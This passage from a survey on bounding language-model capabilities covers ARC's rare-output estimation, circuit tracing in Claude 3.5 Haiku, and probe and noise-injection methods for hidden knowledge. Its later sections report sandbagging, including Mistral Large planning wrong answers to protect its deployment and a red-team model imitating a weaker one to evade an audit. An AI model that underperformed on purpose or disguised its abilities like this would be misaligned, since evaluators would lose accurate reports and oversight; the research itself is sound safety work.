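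These results concern untrained networks, but a network gets its capabilities from training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method has good guarantees only while the weights are random. They suggest dividing a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this for future work. The accuracy guarantee is also an average over random networks, so the estimate for any single network could be far off.

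The general conjecture goes far beyond these results. If it is right, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their weights and the rules of chess, without having them play. The centre's other work in 2025 and 2026 concerns similarly well-defined mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true, and networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. The centre has also started a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions, to improve its algorithms for random networks.

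### Rare outputs of small language models

Before turning to random networks, the centre tried related ideas on trained language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a particular token as the most likely next token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random English words or random hexadecimal characters, with each token drawn independently.

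For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, most of the target tokens would not appear even once in ordinary sampling.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The evaluator draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more likely than it is under the original distribution p, and weights each success by p(x)/q(x). Suppose an input that triggers the output occurs once in 100 million draws from p and once in ten draws from q. Each success then has weight 10⁻⁷. A thousand draws from q produce about a hundred successes, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁸, the true probability. The simpler method changes the probability of each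 input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together make the output more likely.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations and don't need an input that produces the output. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations from each run into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It uses sorting to avoid checking every combination.

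Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition on average, and the bell curve method was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. The simpler importance sampling method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk method did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Quadratic logit decomposition, which presumes independence, did beat ordinary sampling. But the result is negative for the centre's approach, because the methods that search for bad inputs, as a red team would, did better than the one that analyses the model's internals.

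How to score such estimates also matters if someone wants to use them for a ceiling. If p is the true probability and q is now the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a new family of penalties for such estimates, since underestimating can leave real failures undetected and overestimating can waste effort on false alarms. It also proposes breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of eight steps has a one-in-ten chance of following the one before, the final event has a probability of 10⁻⁸, but an evaluator can estimate each step's probability from a modest number of runs.

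Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't depend on finding an input that produces the behaviour. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any message into a 256-bit code. Finding a message that produces a given code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would fail. But if we treat the output as random, we can estimate the probability of that code as 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such a message.

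### From an average to a ceiling

The SHA-256 example also shows why a good estimate of a model's average behaviour isn't an upper limit on what it can do. Anyone can pick a message and compute its code. A random message makes the model produce that code with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, but the chosen message produces it every time. The same problem arises with the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. A random prompt almost never contains the password, so even a perfect estimate of the average score would be an estimate of the suppressed score.

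An average does limit the best score, but usually not by enough to help. If D(x) is the probability of prompt x under the input distribution D, and scores run from 0 to 1, then

score(x) ≤ (average score under D) / D(x)

because prompt x alone contributes score(x) × D(x) to the average. Take prompts of 20 random tokens from the 48,262 in the vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models. Each prompt has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁴. To show that no such prompt always succeeds, an evaluator would have to show that the average is below that number, but Wu and Hilton tested their methods only on probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. The average is more informative if a capability responds to many different wordings, since the successful prompts then have a larger share of the total probability.

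The centre's plan is to search for the distribution as well. In *Competing with sampling*, one process adjusts D to make catastrophic outputs as likely as possible, while another trains the model to make them as unlikely as possible. An evaluator who only wanted to measure a capability could use the first process alone, with C returning 1 when the output solves the task. C has to be a well-defined computation, but it can be complicated. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" by whether another language model finds a bug.

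If D can shrink to a single prompt, then the highest average over all distributions equals the highest score over all prompts, which is the ceiling for prompting. Searching over distributions for that ceiling would be no easier than searching for the best prompt. D could stay broad if an estimator were good enough to detect a capability that only a tiny share of inputs bring out.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) illustrated this with a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it invented newspaper articles from 2032, but the model might detect that the president's name is implausible. So they randomise the name and every other detail they are unsure of, hoping that some combination will convince the model, without needing to know which. If the estimator found that three neurons each check one detail, and that the model misbehaves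 when all three are active, it could calculate the probability of misbehaviour without producing a convincing article.

This still depends on choosing a distribution that contains the trigger. Hilton acknowledged that testers would have to come up with plausible situations, as in any adversarial training. He also suggested that testers might define a distribution by a property, such as all inputs that a cryptographic function maps to a certain code, even if they couldn't produce an example. No existing estimator can do this for a trained language model. Experiments on language models have covered only single tokens, whereas the capabilities that worry evaluators usually involve long outputs and tool use. Like a compact proof, an estimate applies to only one set of weights, so it doesn't cover fine-tuned copies.

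Real prompts also don't come from a distribution that anyone can write down. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 post proposes learning the distribution from examples while keeping the analysis of the model mechanistic. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to fool its examiners, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. The centre has spent very little time on the details of this proposal.

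### Objections to the programme

David Matolcsi worked at the centre for a little over a year and came away sceptical. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that the centre's goal becomes unclear once it accepts that some things inside a network have no explanation and don't need one, because someone then has to decide which regularities need explaining and which are just facts about the data. For example, a language model may have memorised thousands of unrelated facts. No deeper principle explains why it knows each of them, but some of those facts may be what makes it dangerous.

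In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had since returned to the centre replied that it has much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions in 2026 than it had in 2025. The researcher said these answers are bolder and easier to prove wrong, so the centre should succeed or fail sooner, but did not promise that Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

The centre has estimators for random networks. The largest gap, which the 2026 post acknowledges, is that the centre doesn't yet know how to find the structure that training adds or how to describe that structure to an estimator. It currently guesses that the description should be a kind of compression, such as a short program that reproduces the weights. The centre says in the post that it does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type" and that continued failure to find good toy examples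 would be "a huge red flag".

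## What circuit analysis of large language models leaves unexplained

The Alignment Research Center couldn't calculate how often a network with 432 parameters is right. Large language models have billions of parameters, and most researchers who study their circuits try only to explain how a model arrived at a particular answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published such explanations for its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also published figures for how much of the computation the explanations miss, and these matter more than the circuits for setting an upper bound on capability.

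### How an attribution graph is built

Because single neurons are hard to interpret, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that replaces the model's feedforward networks. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder uses only a few of its many features at once, but it predicts a feedforward network's output from its input instead of reconstructing activations that the model has already computed. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token.

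The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add back the difference between its output and the real one as "error nodes". They also copy the model's attention patterns on that prompt without explaining them. The corrected version then reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the researchers have put back whatever the features missed.

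They then draw an attribution graph, which connects the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one node s on another node t is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The total input to a feature is the sum of these influences. Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" gets 2 units from a feature for Texas, 1 from a feature for capitals and 1.5 from error nodes. The graph explains two-thirds of the "Austin" feature's input, but nobody can trace the other third further back because error nodes have no inputs of their own.

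Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential nodes. They can usually remove nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a 236-node graph had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean features account for all the important inputs. Cutting the graph to 55 nodes lowered the score to 0.70, and to 27 nodes, 0.58. Gross and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in their small models, where shorter proofs usually gave looser bounds.

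Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model can take two steps of reasoning before it writes anything.

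### How much the graphs cover

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the transcoder on an 18-layer research model, without the corrections. They used prompts on which the model predicts the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which leaves out the easiest cases. The table combines the results with those for Haiku.

| Measure | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
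| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Same next token without corrections | 50% of test prompts | – |
| Average reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Prompts on which graphs gave satisfying insight | – | about 25% |

Reconstruction errors are usually reported as shares of the output's squared size. If the 21.7 percent figure is too, the missing part of the output is about 47 percent as large as the output itself. The 25 percent figure is the researchers' rough judgement of their own attempts. They add that even in the successful cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of those in the model.

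A graph can also be wrong about the parts it does cover, since the transcoder might compute the same activations differently from the model. To check, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the features and compared the effects in the real model with those in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). But the squared error was about 40 percent, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Larger transcoders were worse at predicting the size of the effects, so adding features won't necessarily fix this.

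Some graphs miss the interesting part because the researchers take the attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. When Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph showed that it answered "(B)" because a feature had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model had identified B as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. But *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that this doesn't usually produce simple circuits, because many attention heads are often involved.

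Unusual prompts cause a more serious problem for a ceiling on what a model can do. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Attackers have good reason to write strange prompts, and an average error measured on ordinary text doesn't show how large the error is on those prompts.

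### The "dark matter" of sparse autoencoders

If the error came only from rare features that the auxiliary network hadn't yet learned, a larger network could eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether this is likely, using publicly available sparse autoencoders for three models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. For an activation x, they split the error into two parts:

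x − SAE(x) = Bx + n(x)

SAE(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction, and B is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation. Bx is the linear part of the error, and n(x) is the remaining nonlinear part.

B predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. It would have predicted none if the error were random noise. A similar calculation predicted between 70 and 95 percent of the variation in the error's size. Large autoencoders also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. The error therefore has a lot of structure, but these results don't show what it represents.

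The linear part shrank as the autoencoders grew. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as autoencoder size increased by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active features was fixed. It fell a little in some other layers. The researchers also trained another autoencoder on the nonlinear part to look for features in it. This autoencoder explained less than one trained on the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. A better procedure for choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

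The model does use the nonlinear part of the error. When the researchers put an autoencoder's reconstruction into the model, the model's predictions got worse, and adding back either part of the error improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size. Engels and colleagues conclude that autoencoders need to get better as well as bigger, for example by using a penalty other than sparsity.

Predicting the size of the error might help estimate how much remains unexplained on ordinary text, but the error's effect doesn't depend on size alone. A small error in a direction that later layers amplify can matter more than a large error in a direction that doesn't affect them.

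### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the unexplained remainder during training instead of explaining it afterwards. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

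They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a set level, and replaced the removed activations with averages. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

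The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records which kind, and an attention head copies this record to the place where the string has to end. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which this circuit uses. Someone could realistically examine the other 32. The components of a second circuit, which determines how many brackets should close a list, have about 1,500 such connections. The researchers think that circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

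Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers therefore say that their method can't fully explain a frontier model or produce an interpretable one. They also picked three circuits that looked simple, and understanding each one took about a day of a researcher's time.

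Researchers made some progress on explaining ordinary models by training a sparse model alongside one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. They call these results preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining every weight would still not show what the weights can do in combination.

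### Predicting failure from a circuit

The bracket circuit comes closer to a ceiling than most, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict failures on inputs they hadn't tested. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. An attention head measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If k of the n tokens are open brackets, the average is roughly proportional to k/n, and a later head chooses two brackets if

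k/n > τ

where τ is a threshold. Suppose τ is 0.05. A nested list with two open brackets passes the threshold only while the text is under 40 tokens long, so the model should get longer lists wrong. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does fail on long nested lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability.

This failure follows from the mechanism, which seems to be what a ceiling needs, but the same formula suggests a way around it. Gao and colleagues also put unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list, which raised k and made the model wrongly close the list with two brackets. The same comment before a long nested list should push the average back over the threshold, so that the model answers correctly. The claim that the model can't close long nested lists is therefore probably true if E contains only ordinary code, and probably false if E also contains code with comments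 like this.

Known components can produce new behaviour when a prompt combines them in a new way. Lindsey and colleagues found that features Haiku uses for arithmetic problems are also active in very different texts that require addition. A researcher who had seen these features only in arithmetic problems might not have predicted that. With 30 million features and a few hundred active at a time, nobody can check every combination.

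An attribution graph also leaves out inactive features by default, even though they can explain a failure. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people or questions suppress them. By changing the activity of these features, the researchers could make the model claim knowledge it lacked or decline a question it could answer. So when Haiku says it doesn't know something, it may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but decline by default. To tell which, an evaluator has to find the inactive features that would have suppressed the default.

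### Backup and parallel mechanisms

Ablation can be misleading when another component takes over from the ablated one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. Suppose a main component adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and its backup adds 2.8 points, but only when the main one isn't working. Ablating the main component alone lowers the score by only 0.2, and ablating the backup alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter much. The researcher has to ablate both together to find out that the model depends on having one or the other.

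A developer might disable a circuit to remove a dangerous ability. As with unlearning, a low score afterwards wouldn't show that the ability is gone, because a little fine-tuning might strengthen a weak backup circuit.

Models also use several mechanisms at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they studied. In the Dallas example, some features for Dallas promote "Austin" directly, without going through Texas. When Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport, one pathway depends on features for Jordan, while another responds to the word "sport" and promotes sports in general.

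The contributions of parallel mechanisms can add up, as the shifts from unexplained parts can in best-case ablation. So even proving that each known mechanism fails on its own wouldn't show that the model fails.

### Why models fail at two-step questions

Peng and colleagues proved that a single attention layer can't always look up one fact through another, but this limit doesn't apply to models with more layers. Trained models with dozens of layers still often fail at such questions when they have to answer immediately. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason inside six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. To complete one of their examples, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model first has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono.

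One team generated 82,020 questions and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. If a model completes the shortened question "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", for instance, it may have learned only that the song and the name occur together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a stricter filter in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

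Biran and colleagues examined what a model had worked out at each layer by copying an activation into a different prompt that led the model to describe what the activation represented. At the end of the song's title, this method revealed the performer in 41 to 78 percent of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the end of the question. They proposed that the models sometimes identify the performer too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about the spouse.

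The timing only partly supports this. In Llama 3 8B, the performer first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But in two of the six models, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Biran and colleagues took questions that combine two facts and that a model got wrong, even though it gave each fact correctly when asked separately. Using a method they call back-patching, they copied an activation from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the computation continue. Depending on the model and the position of the token, back-patching produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions. The weights hadn't changed, so the models already contained what was needed to answer those questions.

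These rates are generous because a question counted as solved if any choice of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so the result resembles pass@k with hundreds of attempts and an answer key. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody yet knows how to choose the layers in advance. But the result does show that these models have the ability in some sense.

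Written reasoning achieves a similar effect much more easily, because a model that writes "John Lennon" before it answers reads the name back in at the first layer. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching. If an evaluator had used their circuit to set an upper bound on the model's ability, that bound would have applied only to answers given without written steps, and only to users who can't change the activations.

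The explanation of the failure is still in doubt. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research in which a model finds the intermediate fact but its higher layers often don't use it. This needn't mean the fact arrived too late. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that models resolve the steps in order from lower to higher layers. Biran and colleagues say other pathways most likely exist.

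### Changes in the model and changes in elicitation

Haiku's success on the Dallas question doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem. Lindsey and colleagues chose this one question, about a well-known city, because their method worked on it, and Haiku reached the answer partly through a shortcut. Haiku also differs from the 2024 models in size, training and data, so comparing them can't show which of these differences explains its success.

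Invented facts allow a cleaner test because a model can't have seen the answer before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. They were therefore able to combine facts, but whether they succeeded depended on how they had learned those facts. An evaluator who had tested only pairs of invented facts would have underestimated what the models could do.

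*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports failures on an even simpler question, in which the prompt contains all the facts. The prompt gives three people's birth years and, for each of three other people, which of the first three was born in the same year. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and none of the models, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data, reliably did better. Other wordings, answer formats and variants of the task didn't help.

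| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | the computation, with the same weights | right answers to 32–66% of questions the models had failed |
| *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* | one of the two facts, from invented to real | failure became success in some cases |
| *Physics of Language Models* | wording, answer format and subject | still no reliable improvement on guessing |
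| Lindsey and colleagues | the model, its training and the question | success on a selected example |

The first three rows are mainly about elicitation or the form of the task, and only the last involves a newer commercial model. The failures in *Physics of Language Models* are fairly good evidence that prompts can't bring out the ability in those models, because the researchers varied the prompts and the results stayed the same. The failures don't set a limit for larger models or models with more training. They also don't conflict with the back-patching result, since Biran and colleagues changed the activations and used facts the models had memorised.

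### Full understanding or useful tools

Gao and colleagues ultimately want to understand a model's computations fully, which interpretability researchers often call the ambitious approach. Setting an upper bound on a large model's abilities probably requires something like it, because any unexplained part could contain an undiscovered ability. The sparse models offer some hope, since researchers can describe a few of their circuits down to single connections. Gao and colleagues would like to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and look for patterns that recur in larger ones. They also consider the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. The Alignment Research Center's approach might avoid that problem, since people don't need to understand its explanations.

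Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours a pragmatic approach that starts from a specific safety problem and judges a method by whether it helps with it, even if much of the model remains unexplained. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argues that interpretability can't provide high reliability on its own and should be one safeguard among several. The error measurements support him, at least for current methods. Lindsey and colleagues are more hopeful about detailed circuit analysis, but they also write that if their own tools found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

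Partial understanding can still improve elicitation. Back-patching was based on an incomplete account of how models answer two-step questions, and it revealed abilities that ordinary testing had missed. A pragmatic researcher can count this as a success, although it raised only the lower bound on what the models can do and did not change the upper bound.

As a compromise, Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model with bridges to a frontier model on a narrow range of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take far fewer resources than explaining the whole model, and they think it could be valuable for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Even if it worked, its conclusions would apply only to prompts like those in that range, and the developer would need another way to limit what happens when a user gives the model other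 prompts.

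## Reading hidden knowledge and deliberate underperformance from activations

Back-patching raised the estimate of what six models could do, although Biran and colleagues only partly understood the circuits involved. Researchers can get similar evidence with even less understanding. They can check whether a model's activations contain an answer that the model doesn't give, or disturb the model slightly and see whether its score rises. Either result would suggest that a low score underestimated the model's ability. It is much harder to use these methods to confirm that a low score is right.

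### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations. To find out whether a model can tell correct answers from wrong ones, a researcher runs it on many pairs of a question and an answer, labels each pair as correct or wrong, and records the activations h in one layer. A linear probe then estimates the probability that an answer is correct as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

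where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model itself doesn't change.

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model knows. If the activation vector h contains 4,000 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels on 4,000 examples, even random ones. A high score on the training examples is therefore no evidence about the model. A probe can also do well on new examples by detecting something other than correctness, such as length, if correct answers tend to be longer. Researchers need controls for both problems.

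### Facts that a model knows but doesn't state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models know more facts than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Given a method S that assigns a score to each answer, the model's knowledge of a fact is

K = (pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

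S may use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs when measuring external knowledge, but it may also use the activations when measuring internal knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external method.

The researchers tried three external methods: the probability that the model would generate the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Their internal method was a linear probe.

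The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions with answers that are hard to guess, such as who someone married or which company makes a product. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each model, used another language model to mark them, and added the recorded answer if it was missing.

To keep the probe from learning the test facts, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions and checked that these didn't reveal the test answers. They mostly used questions that the model had answered correctly, so that its activations probably contained information about which answer was right. The model also generated the wrong answers, which made them plausible. K is calculated by comparing answers to the same question. A probe that only detects the model's uncertainty could classify many separate statements correctly, but detecting uncertainty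 would help much less in choosing between "Volvo" and "BMW".

The probe beat the best external method for all three models on all four types of question. On average, internal knowledge was 40 percent higher than external knowledge in relative terms, but the gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. Asking Llama to verify answers worked almost as well as reading its activations, so an evaluator could have found most of its hidden knowledge with a different prompt.

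One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent, and it never produced the recorded answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The sample contained eight pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, asking for verification ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

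This extreme case occurred in 9 percent of the questions, where the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong one even though the model had failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. After that many failures, an evaluator could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.3 percent of attempts would succeed, but couldn't conclude that the model lacks the fact.

Whether this knowledge counts as a capability depends on what a user can do with it. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models under different ways of choosing an answer.

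| Final answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's usual answer, with the most likely token at each step | 21.2% |
| The most common of 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| The probe's favourite among 1,000 answers | 23.7% |
| The probe's favourite, with the recorded answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A correct answer, if there is one among the 1,000 | 44.3% |

The 23.7 percent is a capability floor for anyone who has the weights and can train a probe. The 32.0 percent measures how often the model and probe together can recognise the right answer once someone has supplied it, so it isn't a capability floor. A user with a short list of candidates might be able to use this ability, for example by ranking every known bus manufacturer. No such list exists for the spouse of an obscure person, and a longer list gives the probe more chances to rank a wrong answer first.

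Gekhman and colleagues studied only single facts and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, partly because the method needs so many marked answers. Their results don't show how much hidden knowledge larger models have, or whether skills can be hidden in the same way as facts.

### Adding noise to the weights

A model that sandbags also has knowledge that its answers don't show. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) looks for this knowledge by adding small random numbers to the model's weights. This noise normally lowers a model's score, but if the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt the cause of the underperformance before it does much damage to the underlying ability, which would raise the score.

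The researchers increased the strength of the noise in 100 small steps and repeated this with five random seeds, which gave about 500 altered copies of each model. They measured the effect by the improvement ratio

φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score that any altered copy reached. They tested models with an instruction to answer badly, models with a password lock, and one model with an incentive to do badly. The table shows some of the results.

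| Model and test | Type of sandbagging | φ when honest | φ when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, school science | instruction | 1.00 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek 7B, school mathematics | password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

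The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version in every comparison Tice and colleagues report. A simple classifier given only φ distinguished sandbagging from honest models with 96 percent accuracy, even on models left out of its training.

The Mistral Large experiment is the most realistic. The system prompt encouraged the model to do its best, but one of the files it had to read contained a developer's note warning that the company would not deploy the model if it did too well at mathematics. The model solved two-thirds of 30 problems, and in some of its written reasoning it planned to give a wrong answer to protect its deployment. Two of the altered copies solved all 30 problems and did not mention the note.

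Random noise has an advantage over fine-tuning as evidence of latent ability, because it contains no information about the task. Choosing the best of 500 noised copies adds at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, of information, which is far too little to teach a model mathematics. But it also favours lucky scores, which may be why honest models often have ratios slightly above 1. An evaluator should therefore retest the best copy on new questions before treating its score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

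A high ratio can also exaggerate how much ability the noise recovered. No score can exceed 100 percent, so Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it scored below 10 percent before noise was added. Guessing among four answers would give about 25 percent. If the model had started at 2.5 percent, noise that only made it guess would have produced a ratio of about 10. (A score that far below chance is evidence of knowledge, because the model has to recognise right answers to avoid them.) An evaluator therefore needs m rather than φ to set a lower bound on the model's ability.

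Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on harder tasks, such as software engineering, where noise could destroy the model's ability before disrupting the sandbagging. Mistral Large is also the only model they tested that underperformed without being told or trained to.

### A blind test of the detectors

Researchers tried probes, noise and several other methods on harder cases in AISI's auditing game, in which a blue team had to find the sandbaggers among five models. Taylor and colleagues explain that honest models caused a lot of trouble because the red team had trained strange but harmless habits into some of the models, hoping the blue team would mistake these habits for signs of sandbagging. The table gives the blue team's confidence that each model was sandbagging, before and after the rules allowed training.

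| Model | What the red team had made | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on nearly everything | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on hacking tasks; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest; sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest; a small Llama model with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

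To win, the blue team had to give sandbaggers a score of at least 90 percent and honest models at most 50 percent, which probably encouraged extreme scores. The result for Yew is still striking because Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which the team had been given as a trusted model for comparison. The team expected Yew to be more capable because it appeared to be larger, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

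The team found no sign in the transcripts that Cedar was holding back. Cedar had learned to imitate the small Llama model's probabilities for each token, so its mistakes looked like those of a weak model. Automated transcript analysis also raised false alarms. In one case, the software counted Baobab's score of 49.9 percent on a science test as evidence of sandbagging because the score was so close to half.

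The blue team's probes did better. The team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and trained a probe to distinguish the resulting activations. The probes indicated deception by Cedar in many evaluations. Analysis after the game confirmed that the readings were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after accounting for whether its answers were right. An exception was noughts and crosses, where the readings tended to be higher when Cedar played well.

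The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the red team had intended, and the team had no reliable way to correct for this. Maple's readings also looked high, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set.

The probes failed on Oak, with readings no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was unlocked. The blue team noticed that something was wrong because telling Oak to sandbag lowered its score without raising the readings. This control is useful for detecting a failed probe, but it doesn't provide a better one. After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty, and these missed Oak's sandbagging too.

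Training on one correct demonstration was still the most successful method, but it caused false alarms. The honest Baobab's score rose by 10 points on a difficult science test, and the trusted Llama model also gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks.

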